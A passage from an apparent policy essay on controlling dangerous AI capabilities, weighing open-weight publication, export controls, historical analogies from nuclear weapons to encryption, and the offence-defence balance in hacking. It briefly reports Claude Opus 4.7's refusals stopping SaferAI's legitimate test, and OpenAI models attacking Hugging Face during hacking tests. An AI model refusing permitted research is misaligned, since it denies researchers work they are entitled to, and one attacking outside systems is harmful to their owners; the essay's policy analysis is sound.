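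A shared interest does not by itself produce a deal, because the benefits and harms of publication fall on different countries. Suppose publishing a model is worth 10 units to China, but terrorists and criminals who use it would do 6 units of harm to China and 6 to the United States. China gains a net 4 by publishing, although the two countries together lose 2. The United States could offer China something worth 5 to keep the model private, and both would be better off. If the harm to each were only 4, China would gain a net 6 by publishing, and the United States would offer at most 4 to prevent it.

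Russia gave up little by locking up its uranium, but Chinese companies win users around the world by publishing weights. China would give up more than the United States under a mutual promise not to publish, because the United States has fewer leading open-weight models to withhold. Access to better chips would be an obvious offer in return, but the United States restricts chips partly to slow China down. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish between terrorists and great powers, but in practice the same chip controls affect both.

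Xi Jinping has publicly supported open weights while stressing human control. The Next Web reports that, in the view of Graham Webster of Stanford, Chinese rules on AI focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse. Qi Haotian, the other Chinese contributor to the Brookings collection, prefers better safeguards and institutions to broad limits on the spread of capabilities, because he fears such limits would hold back poorer countries. Agreement is most likely on biological weapons, because a pandemic would harm both countries and probably few customers want AI that is good at making pathogens more dangerous.

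### Controls on a capability that keeps getting cheaper

To consider what would happen if governments tried to make such controls permanent, Toner imagines a bomb that needs less uranium each year. Real nuclear technology never developed this way, which is partly why inspectors can still concentrate on a limited number of sites.

She concludes that controls on a fixed level of ability become both more invasive and less effective. An invented example shows why both happen. Suppose that ten organisations can afford to build a dangerous model today, and that each year the cost falls to a third and the number who can afford it triples. There would be 810 of them after four years and about 65,600 after eight. If one in a thousand intends harm and inspectors miss one in twenty of those, the expected number of undetected attackers is 0.04 after four years and 3.3 after eight. To keep the risk in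 year eight at its year-four level, inspectors would have to watch 81 times as many organisations and miss only about one attacker in 1,600.

Publishing a model skips most of this process, since anyone who can download and run it joins the group at once. But in the example, controls work best in the first two years, when inspectors would have at most 90 organisations to watch, nearly all of them large companies or governments. Toner's argument is therefore a strong objection to permanent controls but a much weaker one to controls that last a year or two.

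Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would accept much heavier controls. They doubt that defenders can keep up in biology, where new technologies seem much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. They want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to stop frontier AI development everywhere, and eventually to use it. The halt might last decades. It would prevent new dangerous capabilities, but existing ones could still become cheaper unless governments also restricted research on more efficient training. Barnett and Scher's main reason for a halt is the danger of losing control of AI, which Toner excludes from her argument.

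### What the controls cost

The most immediate drawback of controls is that people lose the use of the models. The June order took two models away from every Anthropic customer, including Americans, although the government's stated concern was foreign access. Controls can also hinder defenders. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during OpenAI's tests of their hacking skills in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, among other tools, to defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

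Researchers lose access as well. Claude Opus 4.7's refusals kept SaferAI from finishing its test, and they would presumably hinder a security researcher asking the same questions. Identity checks can restore access for people at well-known institutions, but students and independent researchers may find it harder to prove a legitimate need. Companies can also lose business to foreign competitors. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on release could slow innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models abroad.

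Most of the controls also require collecting information. Companies have to check who their customers are and what they ask, and governments have to record where chips are and who owns them. This resembles ordinary industrial regulation when it covers a few hundred large data centres, but controlling a capability that runs on a home computer would mean watching private citizens.

Finally, someone has to decide who gets access, and that person can abuse the power. Conner imagines an administration that, before an election, secretly approves the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee as a "trusted partner". It could also delay one company's model and let a competitor's through. He accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But outsiders could not check whether it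 was, because the administration published no criteria and was already fighting the company in court over another matter.

### Short and narrow controls

Supporters of limited delay reply that most of these drawbacks come from controls that are broad or permanent. A rule that covers only one dangerous skill leaves the model available for everything else. A rule that expires after a year ends before the capability becomes so cheap that controlling it would require monitoring the public. If verified defenders can use the model in the meantime, they lose little. Toner supports this kind of delay, including the existing practice of keeping the newest models private for some months.

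The reply is largely right about surveillance and lost use, but a control has to be both short and narrow. The June order lasted only 19 days but still cut off every customer. Controls also work better for some skills than for others. A developer can probably remove much of a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses without making it worse at office work. But hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, and Moonshot's filtering left Kimi K3.1 Pro with most of its skill at writing exploits.

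Short controls do not solve the problem of concentrated power either. Exclusive access to a powerful model for the six weeks before an election could be very valuable. Conner addresses this problem more directly by proposing that Congress allow temporary restrictions only if the government discloses them, courts can review them and Congress can overturn them. Governments would also have to resist extending a temporary control each time it expired, because repeated extensions would bring back the drawbacks that Toner describes.

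In the table, "not measured" means evidence of the actual delay is missing. The ceilings are inferences from how far open-weight models lag in hacking, and they do not apply to biology.

| Control | Whom it can stop or slow | Plausible delay | Main costs | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Developers who need large clusters; terrorists only indirectly | Not measured; at most about 4–7 months for leading Chinese developers | Lost sales, tracking of chips, conflict with China | Governments can lift them, but cannot easily recover chips already sold |
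| Protecting weights | Terrorists, criminals and insiders; probably not major intelligence services | Not measured; at most about 5 months for Mythos 5's network skills | Vetting of staff, slower work, loss of foreign researchers | Companies can relax security, but nobody can undo a leak |
| Action against distillation | Developers who copy stronger models | Not measured, and disputed | Monitoring of customers, blocked legitimate users | Companies can restore access, but cannot take back collected answers |
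| Safeguards and identity checks | People using a closed model | Until someone finds a way around them or an open-weight model catches up, recently 4–7 months | Refusals to defenders and researchers, loss of privacy | Easy to change at any time |
| Government review before release | Users of closed American models | 12 and 19 days in two cases; perhaps up to 30 days under the framework | Lost use, less preparation time for some defenders, power open to abuse | Easy to lift, as in July 2026 |
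| Limits on publishing weights | Anyone unable to train or steal an equivalent model | Not measured; lasts until a developer outside the rules publishes | Lost private use, research and defence; possible limits on speech | Governments can lift the limit, but nobody can recall published weights |

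## What earlier dual-use technologies show

Controls on AI are too new for anyone to know what they can achieve over decades. Governments have tried for much longer to control other dual-use technologies, with very different results. More than 80 years after the first nuclear test, only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but the United States fought the spread of encryption software through the 1990s and then gave up. Supporters of AI controls often cite nuclear weapons, while opponents often cite encryption. Each comparison is useful only to the extent that the technology resembles AI in the ways that make control easy or hard.

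### What makes a comparison informative

Governments can control a technology most easily when it needs a scarce input that they can see. A nuclear weapon requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few facilities can produce. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes nuclear controls as an export cartel, which works only if its members have something that nobody can get elsewhere. Control is therefore also easier when there are few suppliers, because one willing seller outside the cartel can undo the members' restraint.

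Controls also last longer if the technology stays expensive and hard to copy. Civilian demand weakens them, since honest customers will object to restrictions. Governments are more willing to hold back if they can check that their rivals are doing the same.

The table scores seven cases on these features. A 2 means the feature makes control easier, a 1 means its effect is mixed, and a 0 means it makes control harder. The scores are rough judgements, and the totals give all six features equal weight, though some may matter more than others.

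| Technology | Scarce, visible input | Few suppliers | Stays expensive | Hard to copy | Little civilian demand | Easy to verify | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Long-range missiles | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Frontier AI model with private weights | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Armed drones | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Intrusion software (hacking tools) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
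| Encryption software | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI model with published weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A frontier model with private weights gets most of its score from hardware. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. AI Frontiers expects this concentration to be temporary and points to reports of large-scale chip smuggling into China. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Some note that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Others suggest that inspectors could verify an AI treaty about as well as a nuclear one if they focused on chips and prepared the methods early.

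Publishing a model's weights lowers the score to that of encryption. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that intelligence agencies can notice reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists crossing a border. A published model crosses borders as a file, which has no equivalent in nuclear history.

AI Frontiers describes a difference between nuclear weapons and AI that is not in the table. Even an old, crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's strategic position, so a treaty can aim to stop countries from getting their first bomb. AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves, so a government that wants to control it has to choose a performance threshold to enforce.

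Hatz thinks an imperfect analogy can still be useful. If a policy worked for nuclear weapons but would fail for AI, the reason it would fail is worth knowing.

### Nuclear weapons

The United States first relied on secrecy, which preserved its nuclear monopoly for four years. An American intelligence report in 1949 gave mid-1953 as the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and 1950 as the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its bomb a few months after the report. Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. According to Hatz, the philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that even the security of Los Alamos, the project's laboratory, would not keep the key ideas of advanced AI from leaking to rivals.

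The United States also proposed international control in the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear work to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, according to one study in Hatz's review, it suspected the plan would lock in American dominance. An American proposal to freeze AI development while American companies are ahead would invite the same suspicion in China.

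By the early 1960s most experts had given up on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an Asterisk essay by Carl Robichaud, who funds work on nuclear risk, cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964. The great majority of the classified and academic studies surveyed called further spread inevitable. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He had learned from a secret study that eight more countries might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel did so by then. India and South Africa followed, and the other four never built a bomb.

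Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while countries that had them promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith and not to share them. The treaty was weak at first. China and France stayed out, and so did several countries with active weapons programmes. In 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive, and the CIA listed ten more countries that might acquire nuclear weapons.

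The Indian test led governments to strengthen the system. Exporting countries agreed on a list of equipment they would sell only under inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union offered to protect allies that gave up the bomb, and they pressured those that hesitated. The United Nations authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. Robichaud thinks the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may have mattered more than any of these measures. The treaty now has 191 signatories, and most of them see little use for a bomb.

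Nuclear inspections were weaker than their reputation. Under a basic agreement, International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit only the sites a country declares. In the 1990s the agency learned that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium and that Iraq had run a covert weapons programme. It then wrote a stricter agreement, which had taken effect in 140 countries by 2023. Robichaud still thinks a careful and patient cheat would probably succeed, because the treaty lets a country enrich uranium for civilian use until it is very close to a weapon.

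Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts 31 countries that at least explored a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (another summary of the paper gives 16), and ten of those acquired weapons. Of the 21 countries that never got a bomb, 14 stopped before launching a programme and seven stopped afterwards, so nuclear restraint owes more to countries that never seriously started than to those that tried and failed.

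The spread of civilian nuclear power led to less weapons proliferation than people feared. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and argues that such programmes create political obstacles to doing so. A country with power stations has foreign suppliers, whose trade it could lose if it sought weapons. AI is less reassuring, because someone can use a programming model to hack without building anything more.

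Controls on nuclear weapons have limited the number of countries that have them much better than the number of warheads those countries build. Ten countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, dismantled its six warheads in 1989. But the United States and the Soviet Union together had 57,000 warheads at the end of the Cold War. The nine countries that still have nuclear weapons had about 12,187 in January 2026, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026).

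Enforcement has also been expensive and never-ending. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the treaty's review conference ended in deadlock over Iran in May 2026, after regional disputes had deadlocked the conferences of 2015 and 2022.

Control and restraint together stopped most countries that considered the bomb, and delayed some of those that were determined to have it. The technology they had to contain changed slowly. Kennedy's advisers worried that the cost of a bomb might fall by a factor of two to five. If the cost of reproducing an AI capability falls threefold a year, it drops fivefold in about 18 months.

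### Missiles and armed drones

A country with a nuclear warhead still needs a way to deliver it, so in 1987 the seven largest Western economies agreed to restrict missile exports under the Missile Technology Control Regime, which later grew to 35 members. By default, members refuse to sell any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The regime is voluntary and has no inspectors.

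The Missile Technology Control Regime had some success with countries that depended on foreign parts and on good relations with Washington. Argentina had been developing the Condor II missile with Egypt and Iraq, but cancelled it in the early 1990s under American pressure. North Korea, which had little to lose, copied Soviet Scud missiles and sold its own versions and designs to Iran, Syria and Pakistan. Iran and Pakistan went on to build longer-range missiles. Controls stopped a few ballistic missile programmes and slowed others, but one determined seller outside the regime did a lot to undermine them.

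Armed drones were harder to control. The United States began firing missiles from drones in combat in 2001 and for years sold armed ones only to Britain. China, which is not a member of the regime, sold them to Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Turkey could not buy armed drones from the United States, so it built the Bayraktar TB2 and exported it widely. The TB2 carries about 150 kilograms, far below the regime's limit, but it has destroyed tanks in several wars. When Canada stopped supplying the drone's targeting cameras, Turkish manufacturers switched to a domestic replacement.

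By 2020 the US government had concluded that its restraint in exporting drones was mainly helping its competitors. It relaxed its reading of the rules so that slower drones no longer faced a presumption of refusal. The threshold for control also mattered much less by then, because small drones, which the rules never covered, were being used as weapons. Islamic State fighters had dropped grenades from hobby drones in the battle for Mosul, and soldiers in Ukraine later built huge numbers of attack drones from commercial parts. The controls redirected the trade in large drones to other sellers and may have delayed some buyers by a few years.

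The missile regime shows how a fixed threshold can go out of date. It set its payload limit at the weight of a simple nuclear warhead. Cheap electronics later made much lighter weapons accurate enough to be militarily useful, and those weapons fell below the limit. An AI rule that counts only training compute has the same weakness if smaller models become dangerous.

### Encryption software

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The American government feared that criminals and foreign powers would use it to hide from investigators, and in the early 1990s it treated strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export encryption software only if it used 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, found one by trial and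 error in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

Anyone could already get much stronger software. Phil Zimmermann had released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had illegally exported a weapon, and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. A university press printed PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally send abroad and scan back into a computer. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with code for the encryption method RSA.

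The government also promoted backdoors that would let it read private messages, but companies and privacy groups resisted. A California court ruled that source code was a form of speech. Online shopping and banking needed strong encryption, and American software companies complained that they were losing foreign customers. In January 2000 the Clinton administration removed most of the limits. Kapoor and Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, attribute the reversal to court rulings and executive action.

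The export limits delayed strong encryption by several years in ordinary products sold abroad. They did not stop anyone who knew where to find it from getting it, including the people the government was most worried about. In 2015, researchers discovered that the limits had also left a weakness, because attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys.

Kapoor and Narayanan use the case to warn against restricting AI companies. They also cite a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced in 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing. Its first draft would have made it a crime to publish bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime, so it did not affect libraries or chemistry teachers.

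The history of encryption is a good guide to what happens after a developer publishes a model's weights, but a weaker guide to how much it matters. Encryption mostly protects people, and its spread did more good than harm. Officials were right that criminals would use it, and ransomware gangs now lock victims' files with strong encryption, but few people would give up online banking to stop them. A model that could guide someone through making a biological weapon might not do more good than harm, and the ease of copying it would then be a reason to keep its weights private from the start.

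### Intrusion software

In the early 2010s, companies such as Hacking Team in Italy and FinFisher in Germany sold governments tools for breaking into phones and computers. Researchers found the tools on the devices of journalists and dissidents. Governments responded through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods and control their export under their own laws. In December 2013 the members added tools for "intrusion software", roughly, software that gets around a computer's defences to take data or change how programs run.

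The members tried to avoid restricting security researchers by leaving intrusion software itself off the list. They covered only the systems that create, deliver or operate it and the technology for developing it. But a researcher who explains how to exploit a flaw is sharing technology for developing intrusion software.

A researcher in Germany who finds a flaw in an American browser might send the manufacturer a working exploit, and an explanation of how it gets past the browser's defences, to show that the flaw is real. On a broad reading of the rule, she would first need an export licence, and users would remain exposed while an official considered her application. A security company with staff in several countries might need licences for its own internal discussions.

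The United States proposed a broad version of the rule in May 2015, and defenders objected strongly. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. Because of the legal complications, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo where researchers hand over flaws for repair. The government dropped the proposal and renegotiated with the other members. In 2017 the members exempted people who disclose flaws or respond to attacks. An American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

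European governments made it harder for some spyware companies to operate. Italy withdrew Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after a hacker published the company's internal files. German prosecutors investigated FinFisher for exporting without a licence, and it went out of business in 2022. But buyers could turn to other companies, including NSO Group in Israel. Israel is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and its government approved NSO's exports. Export controls therefore redirected the trade more than they reduced it, and they did not restrain criminals, who don't apply for licences.

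The 2017 exemptions are the most useful part of this history for AI. Attackers and defenders use the same techniques, so the first rule, which described a technique, applied to both. The members improved it by describing what defenders do with the technique and exempting that. A restriction on AI models that write exploits would need a similar exemption from the start, because correcting the first rule took eight years, far longer than open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones.

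### Technologies that people delayed or never built

All four of these technologies spread to some extent, and people who study control naturally look at technologies that exist. Maas looked beyond these in his survey of restraint for Verfassungsblog, the source of the earlier cases of weather weapons and nuclear-powered aircraft. The survey covers both technologies that arrived late and technologies that people planned and then abandoned.

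Some delays had nothing to do with danger. Weavers worked for about five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733, although the idea is simple. Investors in England ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Electric cars had as large a share of the American market as petrol cars in the 1900s, then lost it partly because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine. Maas also suggests that early investment in other kinds of AI may have delayed neural networks by decades.

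The abandoned projects include the physicist Edward Teller's plan for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", weapons designed to scatter radioactive material. American officials cancelled several space-based missile defences, in part over treaty commitments. Soviet officials dropped OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network. Maas also counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries undertook or considered, most of which they abandoned.

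Maas thinks the spread of technology looks more inevitable than it is, because people easily forget projects like these or dismiss them as unworkable. He adds that the record probably leaves out many abandoned projects because nobody kept public documents about them.

### What people gave up

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which people gave up large benefits by not pursuing a technology. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. The details come from separate case studies by Jeffrey Heninger.

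Geoengineering here means spraying fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year and save the world $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Indirect costs, such as less solar power and possibly smaller harvests, might total $100 billion. No country has tried it. Before 2006 scientists treated the subject as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent scientist and journal editor, broke the taboo, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 a year. Even so, most climate scientists opposed the idea, funding was scarce and environmental groups blocked two planned outdoor experiments.

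Nuclear power spread widely but unevenly. France has produced about 70% of its electricity from it. In the United States, increasingly strict safety rules helped to make reactors begun in the late 1970s nine times as expensive as those begun in the 1960s. To estimate what Americans lost, AI Impacts supposes that nuclear power replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year. Under better regulation, nuclear power might cost $20 less per megawatt-hour, saving $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. Replacing natural gas instead would save about 2,000 lives a year but almost no money directly.

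Germany and Italy rejected nuclear power more deliberately. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government decided to close all its reactors. Closing half of them cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and led to 1,100 extra deaths a year. It saved $0.2 billion by reducing waste and the risk of accidents. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, when 94% rejected new reactors.

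In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which is much faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. More than 38,000 people offered to take part in such trials for Covid-19, but researchers carried one out only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts estimates that earlier trials could have brought the vaccines forward by two months. The pandemic cost the United States $10–22 trillion over 25 months, or $0.8–1.8 trillion for every two months, and multiplying by four gives a rough figure for the world. Two methods of estimating US deaths over the two months give between 20,000 and 110,000, which AI Impacts multiplies by six for the world.

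| Technology | Value forgone | What the people deciding stood to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Nuclear power in the United States, in place of coal | $16 billion a year in cheaper electricity, $30 billion in avoided climate damage, 20,000 lives | Cheaper electricity for utilities and customers, little for regulators |
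| Challenge trials for Covid-19 vaccines | $3–7 trillion and 120,000–660,000 lives worldwide | Perhaps billions of dollars for a vaccine company, nothing for an ethics board |

These numbers are very rough. Vaccine factories might not have been ready two months earlier, and people might have trusted a rushed vaccine less. The nuclear estimate depends on American builders matching South Korean costs. Heninger's claim that the risks of geoengineering are much smaller than those of climate change is contentious, and anyone who rejects it will consider holding back on geoengineering prudent rather than a sacrifice.

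The last column matters more for AI. On these figures, a large country would capture at most 1% of the global benefit of geoengineering, so its temptation was far smaller than the headline figure suggests. AI Impacts is also inconsistent about vaccines. In its case study, it thinks Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions by finishing sooner, but in its overview it doubts this because demand was not about to disappear. The overview calls this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation.

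Earlier dual-use technologies show that institutions can resist strong financial pressure. An ethics board that approves a trial gets the blame if a volunteer dies but hardly any credit if the trial saves thousands of people. Nuclear regulators face similar incentives, and AI Impacts thinks this explains much of their caution. For the same reason, a body with power over AI releases might block too much, as opponents of controls fear.

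A single actor can also break this kind of restraint. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* reports that in April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico, hoping to cool the planet. A few balloons cannot change the climate, so the release did not undo the restraint of others, but one company that publishes a capable AI model has a much larger effect.

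### Two ways to misread the record

A hypothetical example illustrates Maas's point about memory. Suppose inventors propose 100 dangerous technologies, and governments build 40 and drop 60. If people later remember 90% of the technologies built but only 10% of those dropped, they will remember 36 that were built and 6 that were dropped. They will conclude that governments build 86% of the dangerous technologies proposed, when the true figure is 40%.

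Someone who collects examples of abandoned projects can make the opposite mistake, by counting technologies that governments had little reason to build. Suppose 45 of the 60 dropped technologies were useless or far too expensive. Then only 55 of the original 100 were worth having, and governments built 40 of those, or 73%. AI is one of the technologies worth having, so 73% is the relevant figure, and it is closer to the pessimist's 86% than to the 40% from counting all 100.

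Several of the technologies Maas describes do look unattractive. Probably no target would have needed Teller's bomb, and nuclear-powered aircraft were dangerous and costly. Maas concedes that many sponsors stopped because a project seemed unworkable, too expensive or redundant, and others because of infighting or political upheaval. He finds only a few cases in which concern about risk, treaties or public opinion seems to have been decisive. In *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, AI Impacts lists more candidates that it has not yet investigated, including airships, human genetic engineering and the use of nuclear explosions in construction.

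The same doubt applies to nuclear weapons. Many signatories of the Non-Proliferation Treaty probably never wanted a bomb, so the treaty merely recorded their lack of interest. But some countries did try to get one. South Korea and Taiwan, which had rich economies and frightening neighbours, both ran secret programmes and stopped under American pressure. Libya bought equipment from A.Q. Khan's Pakistani smuggling network and surrendered it in 2003.

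The dates when countries acquired nuclear weapons give some further evidence that proliferation can be slowed. Seven countries acquired them between 1945 and 1974, or about one every four years. Only three have done so since, or about one every 17 years, although the physics became better known and many more countries could afford the equipment. Part of the slowdown would have happened anyway, because the keenest and most capable countries went first. But it began at about the time that exporters tightened their rules and the great powers put pressure on their allies, so these measures probably contributed.

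Nuclear controls that stop most countries are useful even if a few still acquire nuclear weapons. North Korea and Pakistan, the usual examples of failure, show that a poor country can get the bomb if it is willing to suffer enough for it. They don't show whether controls stopped less determined countries. Even a delay of ten or twenty years can last longer than the government that wanted the weapon.

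### How much carries over to AI

The conditions that Maas links to restraint, such as a long wait for profits and a single owner, are weak or missing in AI. AI companies sell each version of their models while they work on the next. Ownership is also scattered, whereas in 1945 the US government could have shut down its entire nuclear programme with an order. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

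AI is also harder to restrain than geoengineering because it is further along. The taboo on geoengineering worked because it kept scientists from starting, but AI already has a huge body of research and many people who have staked their careers on it. In nuclear power, restrictions on use also slowed progress, because building fewer reactors meant fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. AI Impacts is unsure whether restricting the use of AI would slow its progress too, since a developer can improve a model privately without selling it.

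Norms carry over better. AI Impacts says an oil executive who secretly sprayed the atmosphere to protect his business would sound like a film villain, and hopes people will come to see reckless AI development the same way. But norms are local, and a government can break one in secret. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then ran an enormous programme to make them. Norms against publishing dangerous model weights would at least be easier to police, because publication can't be kept secret.

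Robichaud advises against despair if the first rules for AI look feeble, because the nuclear regime also began with a weak treaty. Strengthening it took about three decades and shocks such as India's nuclear test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. But nuclear weapons spread slowly enough to give governments those decades. Open-weight models are a few months behind the frontier in hacking, so if a rule takes eight years to correct, as the one on intrusion software did, the capabilities it covers will have long been public by then.

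AI Frontiers makes the more modest claim that export controls give the country imposing them some time before others catch up, and that its government must then decide how to use it. That describes the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and the encryption limits of the 1990s fairly well. In both cases, the government made little use of the time to prepare for when others would have the technology.

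Klyman and Piliero suggest limiting how governments use a technology when it is not possible to limit who has it. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies agreed on rules to prevent dangerous encounters at sea, without giving up any ships. The Outer Space Treaty lets countries build powerful rockets but forbids them to put nuclear weapons in orbit. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not steal commercial secrets by hacking, although both governments kept the ability to hack. Such agreements suit AI better than a ban on possession, since they still make sense after a capability has spread. But they bind only governments, so a hospital attacked by a criminal gang with a downloaded model will have to rely on its own defences.

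## Whether the same AI helps attackers or defenders more

If a gang attacks a hospital with a downloaded model, the hospital can download the same model to defend itself. Whether this makes the contest even depends on the offence-defence balance, meaning how the cost of a successful attack compares with the cost of preventing or absorbing it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, give an exact definition. They begin with a function:

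E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

Here the attacker invests *A*, the defender invests *D*, and E[*S*] is the attacker's expected success, such as the number of computers it can expect to take over. The balance is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that gives the attacker some chosen level of expected success, so a higher number means attacking is easier. If a company spends $1 million a year on security and a gang would have to spend $250,000 to expect one break-in, the balance is 4. If the gang had to spend $2 million, the balance would be 0.5.

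Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on the attacker's aim and method. A model could make it much easier to steal a company's files without making it easier to keep the company's network down for a month. The balance also depends on who the opponents are. Garfinkel and Dafoe distinguish the balance for a typical pair of opponents, such as two European states in the nineteenth century, from the balance for a particular pair, such as England and France.

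Most claims that AI "favours defence" are about a typical attacker and a typical defender, but each victim faces particular attackers. These claims also compare only what each side gets for its money, without accounting for how much it has to spend. A gang with $1 million will probably break into a clinic that spends $10,000 on security, even if the technology favours defenders on average. Access and speed can be just as unequal. A bank that gets a restricted model early and installs security fixes within a day is much safer than a clinic that waits for the public version and installs fixes every few months.

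### What happens when both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens to the balance when both sides invest more. Their main example is the search for zero-days, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them at random and the defender finds *D*. The defender has missed a share (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all the flaws, so the attacker can expect that share of its own finds to be zero-days:

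E[*S*] = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The table shows the result for a program with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard.

| Flaws each side finds | Share the defender has missed | Zero-days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so extra searching by both gives the attacker more zero-days. Once each side finds more than half the flaws, the defender's extra searching removes more zero-days than the attacker's adds. Similarly, a wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an enemy can go round the half wall, as Germany went round France's Maginot Line in 1940.

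In this model, better bug-finding tools have the same effect as more effort on both sides, so AI would help attackers at first and defenders later. But Garfinkel and Dafoe call the short-term effect ambiguous, because two sides using similar tools may find the same flaws, which helps the defender. Unequal effort also makes a large difference. If the defender finds two of the ten flaws and the attacker finds eight, the attacker can expect 6.4 zero-days, compared with 0.4 if the numbers are reversed.

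The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search, although programmers write new code every day, and AI now helps them write more of it. It also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but someone still has to write a repair, and every user has to install it. If the defender finds and repairs all ten flaws but a fifth of users don't update, attackers can still use all ten against that fifth.

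### Advantages of defenders in hacking

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, points out in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) that software companies can search their code for flaws before anyone else sees it. He says defenders far outnumber attackers and own far more of the processors that run AI. Defenders may also have more to gain from AI. A skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses, he argues, so AI adds little to what it can do, whereas defenders are losing and have a strong reason to adopt new tools quickly.

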